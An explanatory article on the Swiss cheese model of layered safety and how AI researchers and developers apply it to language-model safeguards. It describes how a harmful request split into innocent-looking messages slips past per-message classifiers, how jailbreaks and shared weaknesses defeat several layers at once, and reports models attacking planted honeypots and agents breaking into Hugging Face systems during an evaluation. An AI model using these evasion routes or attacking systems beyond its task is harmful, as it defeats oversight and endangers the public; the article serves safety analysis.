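# The Swiss cheese metaphor in machine learning and AI safety

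## What is the Swiss cheese model, and what are its slices in an AI system?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems that have many protections. It shows the protections as slices of cheese, one behind another, each with holes. A danger that gets through a hole in one slice is usually stopped by the next, and harm follows only when the holes in all the slices line up. The British psychologist James Reason published the best-known version in 2000, for doctors. Writers on artificial intelligence began using it in about 2021, mostly to argue that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards instead of waiting for a perfect one.

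### Slices, holes and the accident path

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) wanted people to ask how and why the defences failed when an operation goes wrong, rather than look for the nurse or surgeon who made a mistake, as they usually do. He argued that humans will always make mistakes, but an organisation can change the conditions they work under and put barriers between their mistakes and the patient.

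A slice stands for one such barrier. Some are devices, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; others are people or written procedures. A hole is any weakness that would let the danger past. Unlike the holes in real cheese, Reason wrote, these are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". For example, somebody may mute a patient's alarm, or a ward with enough staff at noon may have too few at three in the morning. An organisation can therefore run for years with holes in every layer and no accident, until the holes briefly line up and open what Reason called a trajectory of accident opportunity. In the drawing, this is an arrow from "hazards" through the slices to "losses".

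Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, and their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. In his example, Chernobyl, operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by the decisions of designers, managers and procedure writers, and they may exist for years before they contribute to an accident. They can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or be lasting holes in the defences, like an alarm that gives false readings. The decision behind a latent condition need not have been a bad one. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that this is why Reason, on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, stopped using his earlier term, latent "errors". Latent conditions matter in practice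 because people can find and repair them before an accident, whereas specific active failures are hard to foresee.

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short explainer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists slices that guard against wrong-site surgery, such as operating on the left knee instead of the right. They include conventions for identifying left and right on scans, a rule that someone signs the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a check of the record and the mark in the operating room. Suppose a technician labels a scan the wrong way round. This active failure is a hole in the first slice. Normally the patient would reveal the error by pointing to the sore knee at the first meeting, but the hospital has scheduled appointments so tightly that the surgeon signs the knee from the scan without asking. The tight schedule is a latent condition, created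 by people who weren't thinking about this risk. If the team in the operating room then hurries its check, the surgeon removes cartilage from the healthy knee.

Larouzee and Le Coze date the first sketch of the model to an evening in 1987, when Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, suggested the cheese in the early 1990s. By then, Reason had published several more elaborate diagrams, and the famous one is a simplification.

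The Swiss cheese model is simple enough that people interpret it in different ways. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed the drawing to health care quality professionals with its labels hidden, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. About 72% took a slice to be a barrier that protects patients, but only 31% recognised an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although adding slices is the lesson AI writers have mostly drawn from the model. The volunteers were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so these figures may well understate the confusion.

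### Defence in depth, and the question of independence

The Swiss cheese model rests on an older and broader principle called defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. The term is military in origin. *Defense in depth*, a historical account from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces its nuclear use to the Manhattan Project, where the people responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford set up multiple "lines of defense" against a catastrophic release. By 1957 the principle had appeared in an official report on reactor accidents, which argued that even a destroyed core would not endanger the public unless two additional lines of defence also failed (NRC, 2016).

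Nuclear engineers later worked this out in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels. First, good design and construction should keep abnormal operation rare. Second, control and monitoring systems catch the deviations that still occur. Third, safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for. Fourth, if these fail too, staff try to limit a severe accident. Fifth, emergency services outside the plant reduce the harm from radioactive material that escapes. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) points out that usage has never been uniform, and some agencies count only two levels, prevention and mitigation.

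Defence in depth is a principle for designing systems, while Reason's model explains how harm got past the defences that designers built. The two are closely related, since Wreathall brought defence in depth with him from the nuclear industry. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) lists the Swiss cheese model among several similar ideas of layered defence, and gives an example that fits both. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up made two others useless, and the fourth prevented the detonation.

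Goldsboro shows the value of having four mechanisms, but it also shows the risk of assuming that they fail independently, because a single event disabled two of them. Two safeguards fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if they are independent, and much of people's confidence in extra layers depends on that calculation.

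Reason never claims in his article that his slices have this property, and if anything he suggests the opposite. He wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Others still attribute the assumption to the model. Perneger's summary describes the holes as opening and closing "at random", and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, lists independent barriers among the model's assumptions. The drawing probably encourages this reading, since the slices are separate and nothing connects a hole in one with a hole in another. In the knee example, the mislabelled scan could connect two holes. If the team in the operating room had taken its time but checked the surgeon's mark against the same scan, the check would have passed.

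Defence in depth treats independence between levels as something engineers have to achieve. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* call the independent effectiveness of the levels "a necessary element". The agency's 1996 report warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it, and it calls for redundant safety systems to be kept physically apart. Sometimes engineers cannot make the levels independent. For the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, the report relies instead on careful choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra safety margins. Engineers can also get it wrong. At Fukushima, the plant's owner had left too many layers exposed to the same flooding. Ee and colleagues recall that one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several of the backup batteries.

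### Where the slices sit in a language model

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as a slice. Some count whole research fields or company practices, while others count pieces of software. Ee and colleagues propose sorting safeguards by function, by the stage of development at which they apply, or by the attack technique they counter. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, sorting by stage is the easiest to follow.

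A developer first trains a large network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of science, and it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Data filtering is a slice at this stage. The developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on making a pathogen spread more easily, before training so that the model never learns it. The holes in this slice are the dangerous documents that the filter missed and the dangerous knowledge that a capable model can piece together from harmless documents.

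More training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Part of this, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. The model learns a strong tendency to do so from examples, but it may still answer a harmful request that resembles none of them. Ee and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had found ways to automatically generate text that gets past a model's trained refusals.

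Once the assistant is in service, the developer can add classifiers, which are models used only to judge whether a text is harmful. They are often made from the same base model as the assistant. An input classifier checks the user's message before the assistant receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer. Each classifier scores how harmful the text is, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets more harmful text through, but lowering it blocks more harmless messages from people such as chemistry students and novelists. The developer's choice of threshold therefore partly determines the size of the hole in this slice.

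Access controls limit who can use the model or its riskiest abilities, and who can reach its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any classifier and train away its refusals, so a hole in this slice can remove several other slices too.

The last slice is governance, which consists of decisions about whether to release a model, outside audits, and the safety frameworks in which companies state what protections they will require at each level of danger. Governance determines which other slices exist and how well they are tested, but it doesn't act on individual requests. Safety science has long counted governance among the defences. The IAEA lists an effective management system first among the things that provide defence in depth, and the first layers in Reason's early diagrams were managerial. But a hole in governance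 is much more like one of Reason's latent conditions than a gap in a filter.

The number of slices in a system also depends on the hazard. AHRQ describes a slice as a precaution against a particular hazard, and language models present at least two kinds of hazard. A user may want help with something harmful, or the model may do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting files during an ordinary task. An input classifier does not count as a slice against such a deletion, because the user's request was innocent.

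### One harmful request

Take an invented case of the first kind. Someone wants instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium and turns to a commercial chatbot.

The access controls come first. The company reserves its least restricted version for laboratories it has vetted, but anyone with an e-mail address can use the ordinary version. Next, the input classifier scores the message. It gives a blunt request a high score and blocks it. The person then tries a string of small questions, each of which could come from a microbiology course. The classifier passes them all because it scores each message separately.

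The questions then reach the model. Its safety training would make it refuse if the whole request came in one message, but that training included few long conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges slowly, so the model begins to answer. The next slice is the data filtering, done many months earlier. If it had kept the model from learning the crucial steps, the answers would be vague or wrong. But the filter missed a doctoral thesis in a language it handled badly, so the answers are good. The last slice, the output classifier, also checks one message at a time. It finds a passage that could appear in a textbook and lets it through.

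No employee did anything wrong that day. The active failure was the model's own compliance, which takes the place of the nurse's or surgeon's act in Reason's hospital. The latent condition dates from the release review, when the company tested both classifiers only on single messages, because long conversations cost more to test, and the auditors accepted the results. That decision was a common cause, like the wave at Fukushima but far less visible, and it left a hole in the same place in two slices. Unlike a mislabelled scan, the person asking reacted to the first refusal by changing the wording until the request got through the hole.

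The last of the IAEA's five levels of defence for nuclear plants deal with accidents that prevention has failed to stop. For a chatbot, the equivalent is staff who read the logs, notice misuse and close the account, or withdraw the model if the misuse spreads. Ee and colleagues reviewed the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023 and found gaps that included monitoring after release and response to incidents.

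## How did the image enter machine learning research?

The Swiss cheese model entered machine learning as an argument about what researchers should study. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes a drawing in which each slice is a field of research. Later writers kept the drawing, or the principle of defence in depth behind it, but changed what the slices represent. For some, they are an organisation's practices, and for others, they are software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The change matters because a good argument for funding several fields of research doesn't necessarily justify trusting several software filters.

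### Research fields as slices

Hendrycks and his three co-authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They wanted to persuade other machine learning researchers to take up safety, and they proposed four fields:

- **Robustness** research aims at models that cope with unusual situations and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for instance, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
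- **Monitoring** research gives human operators ways to notice trouble, such as detectors for unfamiliar inputs and tools for finding harmful behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model.
- **Alignment** research tries to give models goals that match what people want. One program learned to score highly in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.
- **External safety** deals with a model's surroundings, including the security of the software it runs on and the judgement of the institutions that use it.

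The drawing appears near the end of the paper and shows these fields as layers of protection, meant to stop harms ranging from road accidents to cyberattacks. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks explained that the paper was aimed at academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

The paper does not define a hole. The natural reading is that a hole is an unsolved problem. In 2021, for example, systems built to detect unfamiliar images could not reliably flag random noise. A hole could also be a mistake that nobody has noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that safety methods need to be tested over time, and cite Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the flaw.

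Five versions of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared between 28 September 2021 and 16 June 2022, and the first already contains the Swiss cheese drawing. Hendrycks and colleagues later changed how they described the research fields. They renamed external safety "systemic safety", and they described alignment at first as "steering ML systems" and in the last abstract as reducing hazards inherent in the model. By then the abstract defined all four fields by what they do about hazards, which suits the drawing better. Someone may have applied the Swiss cheese model to AI before them. The model was already familiar in aviation and medicine, and the caption introduces it without explaining it or citing Reason. However, no earlier example in AI writing is widely known.

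The drawing doesn't quite match the paper's argument. In Reason's model, harm requires every slice to fail. The paper's conclusion is nearly the reverse, that safety requires research on all four problems because each field deals with dangers the others don't address. A model with well-chosen goals could still be vulnerable to an attacker, or misread a situation unlike anything in its training. If alignment research does nothing about attackers, it isn't a slice that could block them, so a failure of robustness alone would let them through.

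The picture fits better where monitoring can back up alignment, because a detector of unusual behaviour may catch a model that is exploiting a badly specified goal. Hendrycks and colleagues call the four problems "interconnected and interdependent", and the drawing a "highly simplified model". Some of the links between the problems are dangerous. They point out that developers increasingly derive many models from a single upstream one, so one compromised model could widely spread its backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. If a chatbot's filters come from the same base model as the assistant, a backdoor could leave a hole in the same place in several slices.

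The paper comes closest to Reason's own concerns in its introduction, which discusses problems that the drawing leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in development. They also describe how Boeing, trying to keep pace with its competitors, made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX, which led to two crashes and 346 deaths. Reason would have called decisions like these latent conditions. The drawing also omits policy and governance. Hendrycks and colleagues considered both integral to safe deployment, but kept to technical research because they expected most of their readers to be technical.

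### Practices as slices

The research organisation Rethink Priorities used the principle of defence in depth without the Swiss cheese image. In an undated call for suggestions that cites work from 2021, its staff described a project on preventing catastrophic AI failures, which they defined as accidents or unintended uses that kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion, for example in managing a power grid. Their sample layers include background checks on staff, procedures for choosing partners and investors, better human supervision of models during and after training, and tools against unauthorised use of a model, comparable to the locks on nuclear weapons.

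The staff asked readers for as many layers as they could think of, including speculative ones. That is a reasonable way to start, but a long list doesn't necessarily provide defence in depth, which the staff defined as "multiple redundant layers". Layers are redundant only if they guard against the same thing. Background checks might keep a saboteur away from the model that runs a power grid, but they would do nothing if the model misjudged electricity demand in a heatwave.

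Hendrycks used the metaphor again in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The slices are now safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Anomaly detection, which was one topic within monitoring in 2021, is now a separate slice. The harm is a catastrophe that starts inside an organisation building or using AI, and a hole is a lapse in one of its practices, such as a red team's failure to test long conversations.

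Safety culture fits awkwardly as a slice because it doesn't stop anything by itself. It affects how seriously people take red teaming, security and the other defences, so an organisation with a poor safety culture will probably have holes in several slices at once. Governance plays a similar role in a language model's defences.

In an October 2023 report, Ee and colleagues borrow methods from cybersecurity. Their slices are the activities a developer uses to manage risk, and the harms they consider include AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. They usefully distinguish breadth, which means covering many parts of a system and many risks, from depth, which means covering them in several ways. Rethink Priorities' list has plenty of breadth, but its depth depends on the accident.

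The three ways Ee and colleagues propose to sort safeguards also leave different gaps. Sorting by stage of development can miss work that belongs to no single stage, such as security against insiders. Sorting by attack technique covers deliberate attacks but not accidents. Sorting by function covers more but makes it hard to set priorities. These gaps are missing activities, whereas Reason's holes are weaknesses in existing defences. To find the gaps, Ee and colleagues recommend a detailed catalogue of measures for AI. Conventional cybersecurity had one from the US standards agency NIST, with 1,000 measures in 20 families.

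Ee and colleagues also ask for "multiple independent measures" in the most important categories, much as the IAEA does for nuclear plants. Because they take deliberate attackers seriously, they suggest limiting public access to their proposed databases of attack techniques. Attackers could also use a list of holes, a problem that did not arise in Reason's hospitals.

### Filters as slices

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues used the slices to represent safeguards within the software itself. They worked at Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, and presented the paper at a software architecture conference in April 2025. Each slice is a runtime guardrail, a check that operates while an agent is in use. In an agent, a language model plans and carries out a task, often with tools such as a web browser.

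*Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024), another version of the paper, credits the Swiss cheese model with inspiring a design that has three dimensions: quality attributes (properties such as security or privacy), pipelines (series of processing steps) and artifacts (things the software uses or produces, such as plans). Roughly, the design arranges guardrails by what they protect, when they act and what they inspect.

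An example from 2021 shows how the meaning of the slices had changed. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight but books one to the wrong destination, which they saw as a reason to study robustness. An engineer who treats the slices as guardrails would put one check on the assistant's plan and another on the payment. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Portland, meaning the one in Maine, and the assistant picks the one in Oregon. The first check compares the plan with the request, finds "Portland" in both and passes it. The second asks the user to confirm a flight to Portland, and the user clicks yes. Both checks worked as intended, but they missed the error because both relied on the same ambiguous word.

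*R2AI* (2025), a paper about AI that can resist attacks and recover from failures, adds earlier saved versions of a system as further slices. If the current version turns out to be unsafe, its operators can go back to one that worked. This cannot undo harm that has already happened, so saved versions are more like the later levels of nuclear defence, which limit an accident, than like a filter that blocks a request. Because each version is built from earlier ones, poisoned data in an early round of training might leave the same flaw in every version saved after that round, and restoring one of those would not remove it.

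*CivicShield* (2026) is a design for chatbots that governments offer to the public. Its seven layers are meant to stop attacks spread over several messages, like the series of innocent-looking questions in the earlier example about a bacterium. The design explicitly follows Reason's model, with the known weaknesses of each layer as the holes. *CivicShield* estimates the chance that an attack gets through all the layers by multiplying their individual failure rates. By this calculation, seven layers that each missed one attack in ten would together let through one in ten million.

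That calculation requires layers that fail independently. *CivicShield* offers layers that are designed independently, but two engineers working separately can still overlook the same trick. The design also includes mechanisms that span the layers, such as isolation between components and a supervisor of other parts of the system. These could contain a failure, but a fault in the supervisor might also affect several layers at once.

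### When several slices are really one

By 2026 the image was common enough in AI writing to attract criticism. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) places it among the older models that safety science has moved beyond. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) keeps the model but objects that some practitioners treat a single layer as several. It calls this a "donut", because a donut has one big hole and nothing behind it.

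A model that its developer has made safer in several ways still counts as one layer, though it is often mistaken for several. Further training can make it refuse more requests, "unlearning" can remove dangerous knowledge, and instructions in the prompt can ask it to behave (the paper calls these "Pretty Please prompts"). These measures may shrink the hole, but the paper calls the result a doughnut with sprinkles. The paper also advises against using a model to guard itself, because the same manipulation, such as a jailbreak (wording that defeats a model's safety training), could work on both the model and the guard.

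Applied strictly, this rule would count data filtering and safety training as one slice in the bacterium example, not two, because both take effect inside one model. That is probably too strict here. An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still gets nothing useful if the model never learned the crucial steps, so the two protections can fail separately. The rule is more convincing for safety training and a polite instruction in the prompt, since both depend on the model complying, and an attacker who overcomes one has probably overcome the other.

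The table compares the uses. Most of its entries for holes follow from what the slices represent in each use rather than from an explicit definition.

| Work | What a slice is | What a hole is | Harm to be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | A field of safety research | An unsolved or unnoticed problem | A wide range, from accidents to cyberattacks |
| Rethink Priorities, undated | A practice, procedure or technical tool | A failure of that measure | Accidents or unintended uses with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
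| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023 | A practice or quality of an organisation | A lapse in that practice | Catastrophes that start inside organisations |
| Ee and colleagues, 2023 | An activity in managing risk | A function, stage or attack that no activity covers | Catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems |
| Shamsujjoha and colleagues, 2024–25 | A check that runs while an agent works | Behaviour that the check does not recognise | Unsafe behaviour by an agent |
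| *R2AI*, 2025 | Among others, an earlier saved version of the system | A flaw that the earlier version shares | Failure of the current version |
| *CivicShield*, 2026 | One of seven layers around a government chatbot | A known weakness of that layer | Attacks spread over several messages |
| *From Alignment to Access Control*, 2026 | A separate protection, with each model counted once | A security gap | Breaches of the policies set for an AI system |

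The slices have tended to shift from research fields to practices to filters, with some exceptions. Rethink Priorities had technical tools on its list from the beginning, and Hendrycks used the Swiss cheese model again in a 2022 paper with Mazeika and a 2024 textbook. Still, most of the newer slices are things an engineer can install, and an engineer who installs one wants to know how much safer it makes the product.

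### Why the research argument doesn't carry over to filters

The case for funding several fields of research needs only modest assumptions. Nobody knows in advance which field will produce something useful, and each addresses some dangers that the others neglect. If two fields solve the same problem, the funder has wasted some money, but the problem is still solved. In Ee and colleagues' terms, this is mainly an argument for breadth.

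Layering several filters against harmful requests adds protection only to the extent that they miss different requests. Suppose two filters, tested separately, each stop 90 of 100 harmful requests. The second filter adds nothing if both miss the same ten, but together they stop all 100 if no request gets past both. The separate scores are the same either way, so a developer can tell which is the case only by running both filters on the same requests and comparing what they miss.

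*CivicShield* draws each of its layers from a different field, which is supposed to ensure that they are diverse. This may well help, since a monitor that inspects a model's internal workings could catch a request whose wording fools a filter that only reads text. But methods from different fields are often combined in one product, where they can come to share weaknesses. Suppose robustness researchers publish a collection of known attacks, and a company uses it to train both the assistant's refusals and the input classifier, and then to test them. A new kind of attack would have a good chance of getting past both layers, and the test would not reveal this.

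An extra filter can also weaken another slice, which an extra field of research rarely does. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors with few false alarms, because operators who get too many stop paying attention, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A third filter may catch a few more harmful requests, but if it also flags thousands of innocent ones, the employees who review them will start approving requests without checking them carefully.

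## What do AI developers use layered protection to justify?

AI developers appeal to layered protection when they explain why a model is safe enough to release. They usually write about "defense in depth", or just about layers, without mentioning Swiss cheese. They use the idea to support three conclusions: that no single safeguard has to be perfect, that the remaining risk is low enough for release, and that a known weakness in one layer is tolerable.

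Each conclusion needs different evidence. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and an output classifier checks its answers. If the classifier catches the answers to even a few of the other ten, the refusals don't have to be perfect. Before tolerating the weakness in the refusals, the developer should test the classifier on those ten requests, since it may do worse on them than on others. To decide whether to release the chatbot, the developer also has to judge how often people will make such requests and how much harm an answer could do.

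### What the developers stack

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse by people, they would train the model to refuse harmful requests, suppress its dangerous knowledge, monitor its use, restrict access and protect its weights. They would also prepare the outside world, for example by helping power utilities fix flaws in their software. This preparation resembles the emergency services in the IAEA's fifth level of defence. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment, where the AI itself knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The first is to train the model to behave as intended. The second is monitoring and access controls,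 which should limit the damage if training fails, as a company might limit what a disloyal employee could do.

Shah and colleagues use the phrase "defense in depth" for both hazards. At one point they cite a source for it, a 1990 work by Reason that is older than the cheese drawing. Their overview diagrams have boxes for training and deployment where Reason's diagram has slices.

*How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth as one of OpenAI's five core principles. The company says it draws on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and layers its defences so that "all of them would need to fail" before a safety incident occurs. It trains its models to hold safety values, follow instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist manipulation. Around the model, it adds monitoring, intelligence gathered from public sources, and information security.

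Some of these layers don't back each other up. Information security may stop a thief from copying the model, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from talking the model into a harmful answer, so that customer can succeed without every layer failing. The four kinds of training also act on the same model, so they would count as one layer with a smaller hole under the rule in *From Alignment to Access Control*.

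OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. To stop attackers from using these abilities, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers, later detection of misuse, and limits on access. It relies on alignment and monitoring to keep Astra from doing harm that nobody asked for. The announcement describes the safeguards as layers, but it doesn't mention Swiss cheese or use the phrase "defense in depth".

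Anthropic comes closest to Reason's idea. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections but adopted them as a precaution. One of the policy's seven criteria for the safeguards around a released model, headed "Defense in depth", called for a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers".

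It isn't clear how many layers Anthropic has. An earlier plan had four main layers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists four measures under defence in depth: real-time classifiers, monitoring after the event, a bug bounty for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from the same month, counts the model's safety training and the classifiers as the protections, and treats the other measures as ways to detect when someone has got past them.

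The second count better reflects how these measures work. A bug bounty can shorten the time a hole stays open, because Anthropic can retrain the classifiers once somebody reports a jailbreak, but the bounty itself doesn't block any requests. Reason's holes also open and close, though no slice in his drawing is meant to close the holes in another.

Anthropic also lists its bug bounty under four of the seven criteria. Payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. If they were too low to compete with the black market, Anthropic's case would weaken on all four criteria. The company recognises this risk and plans to check whether jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

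| Source | Harm | Main layers | Wording | Evidence about the layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Severe harm from misuse or misalignment | Training, monitoring, access restrictions, security of the weights | "Defense in depth", citing Reason | A plan for testing them |
| OpenAI, statement of principles | Misuse, misalignment and social disruption | Several kinds of training, monitoring, public intelligence, information security | "Defense in depth" | A mention of end-to-end tests, without results |
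| OpenAI, on Astra | Severe cyber harm | Refusals, classifiers, later detection, limited access, alignment, monitoring | "Layers" | Separate results for refusals and alignment; one retrospective test without figures |
| Anthropic, on ASL-3 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safety training, classifiers, and several ways to find and repair failures | "Defense in depth" | Combined scores for the classifiers; an estimate of how often the whole system will fail |

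### No single safeguard has to be perfect

This conclusion needs the least evidence of the three, and developers have little alternative to it. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. They point to image recognition, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar problem over a decade and still haven't solved it. They therefore want other protections in addition to the model's refusals. OpenAI also thinks any single intervention is unlikely to be the "solution".

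In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) explain the reasoning behind such statements. They contrast defence in depth with a "unitary model", which looks for one extremely reliable technique. In their example, ten techniques that each fail once in ten cases are far safer than one that fails once in 100, provided that the ten fail independently. If the ten always fail together, the single technique would be ten times safer.

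Shah and colleagues recommend combining several ways of detecting misuse because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes". Human reviewers, for instance, are slow, but a trick that fools a language model may not fool them. This is plausible, and it would be enough to show that a detector doesn't have to be perfect, but not how much a second detector helps. Shah and colleagues say that the research they cite on combining techniques had not quantified the benefit.

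Some combinations of detectors don't work like slices of cheese. Shah and colleagues also suggest combining detectors to save money, with a small model checking every request and passing only the uncertain ones to a larger model. The larger model decides those cases, but it never checks a harmful request that the small model confidently classified as safe. A developer who counted this arrangement as two slices would overestimate its protection.

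### Is the remaining risk low enough?

Shah and colleagues want developers to support release decisions with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The simplest safety case is that the model is not capable of causing the harm, so it needs no extra safeguards. Layers become important once the model is capable of it. The developer then asks a red team to get past the safeguards, and gives it advantages, such as exact knowledge of how the safeguards work or weakened versions to attack, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The red team should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

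This kind of exercise can test the layers together, so it could reveal whether their holes line up. But it measures how hard an attack is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. They also point out that an attacker can switch to a competitor's less secure model. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore still do little to reduce the risk to the public.

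Anthropic made the most detailed case that its layers were sufficient. It considered confident estimates of catastrophic risk infeasible, so it set itself a qualitative standard instead of a numerical limit on risk. The standard was to identify the most likely ways that its models could help someone make and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. The company explicitly rejected stricter readings of its own policy, under which the safeguards would have to be 100% effective or cover every unlikely route. Its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient meant that they met the standard it had set, and someone who accepted all its evidence could still think that standard too low.

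The argument concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that work for most questions in a field. Anthropic thinks that an amateur would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would be of little use. It then reasons roughly as follows:

- Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, only four people got answers to all eight test questions.
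- Few people have a reason to look for them, because the classifiers block a narrow range of subjects and legitimate users can apply for an exemption.
- If someone does publish one, the bug bounty or the contractors will probably bring it to Anthropic's attention.
- Anthropic can then repair the classifiers, often within one to ten days, and each repair may also stop some new attacks.

Anthropic concluded from this that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The figure is valuable because it covers prevention, discovery and repair together, whereas most other numbers that developers publish describe one safeguard. But it is a forecast that Anthropic made before it had run the full system.

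The forecast is also reassuring only if attackers need help for weeks. Somebody might be able to collect a detailed plan on a single day when a jailbreak works, then follow it for months without the model. Anthropic considered this possibility and said it had no confident view of how likely it was. It left short interactions out of its main analysis because it expected people with months available to benefit far more from ongoing advice. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how people make weapons, and adding another classifier would not make it more certain.

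Anthropic did publish some scores for safeguards working together. In its automated tests, it counted a harmful request as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the model's answer. Scoring the two checks together is better than scoring them separately, but it gives little evidence about layers of different kinds. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from the same written list of permitted and forbidden uses, so a mistake in that list could affect both checks. The company also warned that the classifiers it deployed might be weaker than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms.

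Other routes to the same harm have fewer layers of protection. Security is the main obstacle to stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company has begun to limit how fast data can leave its systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limit low enough to detect a theft before the thief can finish copying them. The ASL-3 standard doesn't cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

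Someone could also ask a series of harmless-looking questions, like the person in the earlier example about a bacterium. Anthropic considers this unlikely to work because it designed the classifiers to block such attempts. But that reason only describes how one layer is meant to work, and developers use several layers because individual layers don't always work as intended.

OpenAI drew a firmer conclusion about Astra, stating that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also planted targets, called "honeypots", to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. Sol went after them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

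These are large improvements, but they concern the model on its own. OpenAI ran the honeypot tests without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its jailbreak tests of the main model measure "only one layer" of the safety stack, and that classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain in practice. This is probably true, but working out how many attacks get past both the model and the classifiers requires knowing how well the classifiers perform on requests that Astra fails to refuse, and *Path to Astra* doesn't give that figure.

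That announcement does mention one test of safeguards in combination. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI tested the incident retrospectively and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had suitable layers but was not using them in the evaluation. A score for the combined safeguards on public products would not have revealed that.

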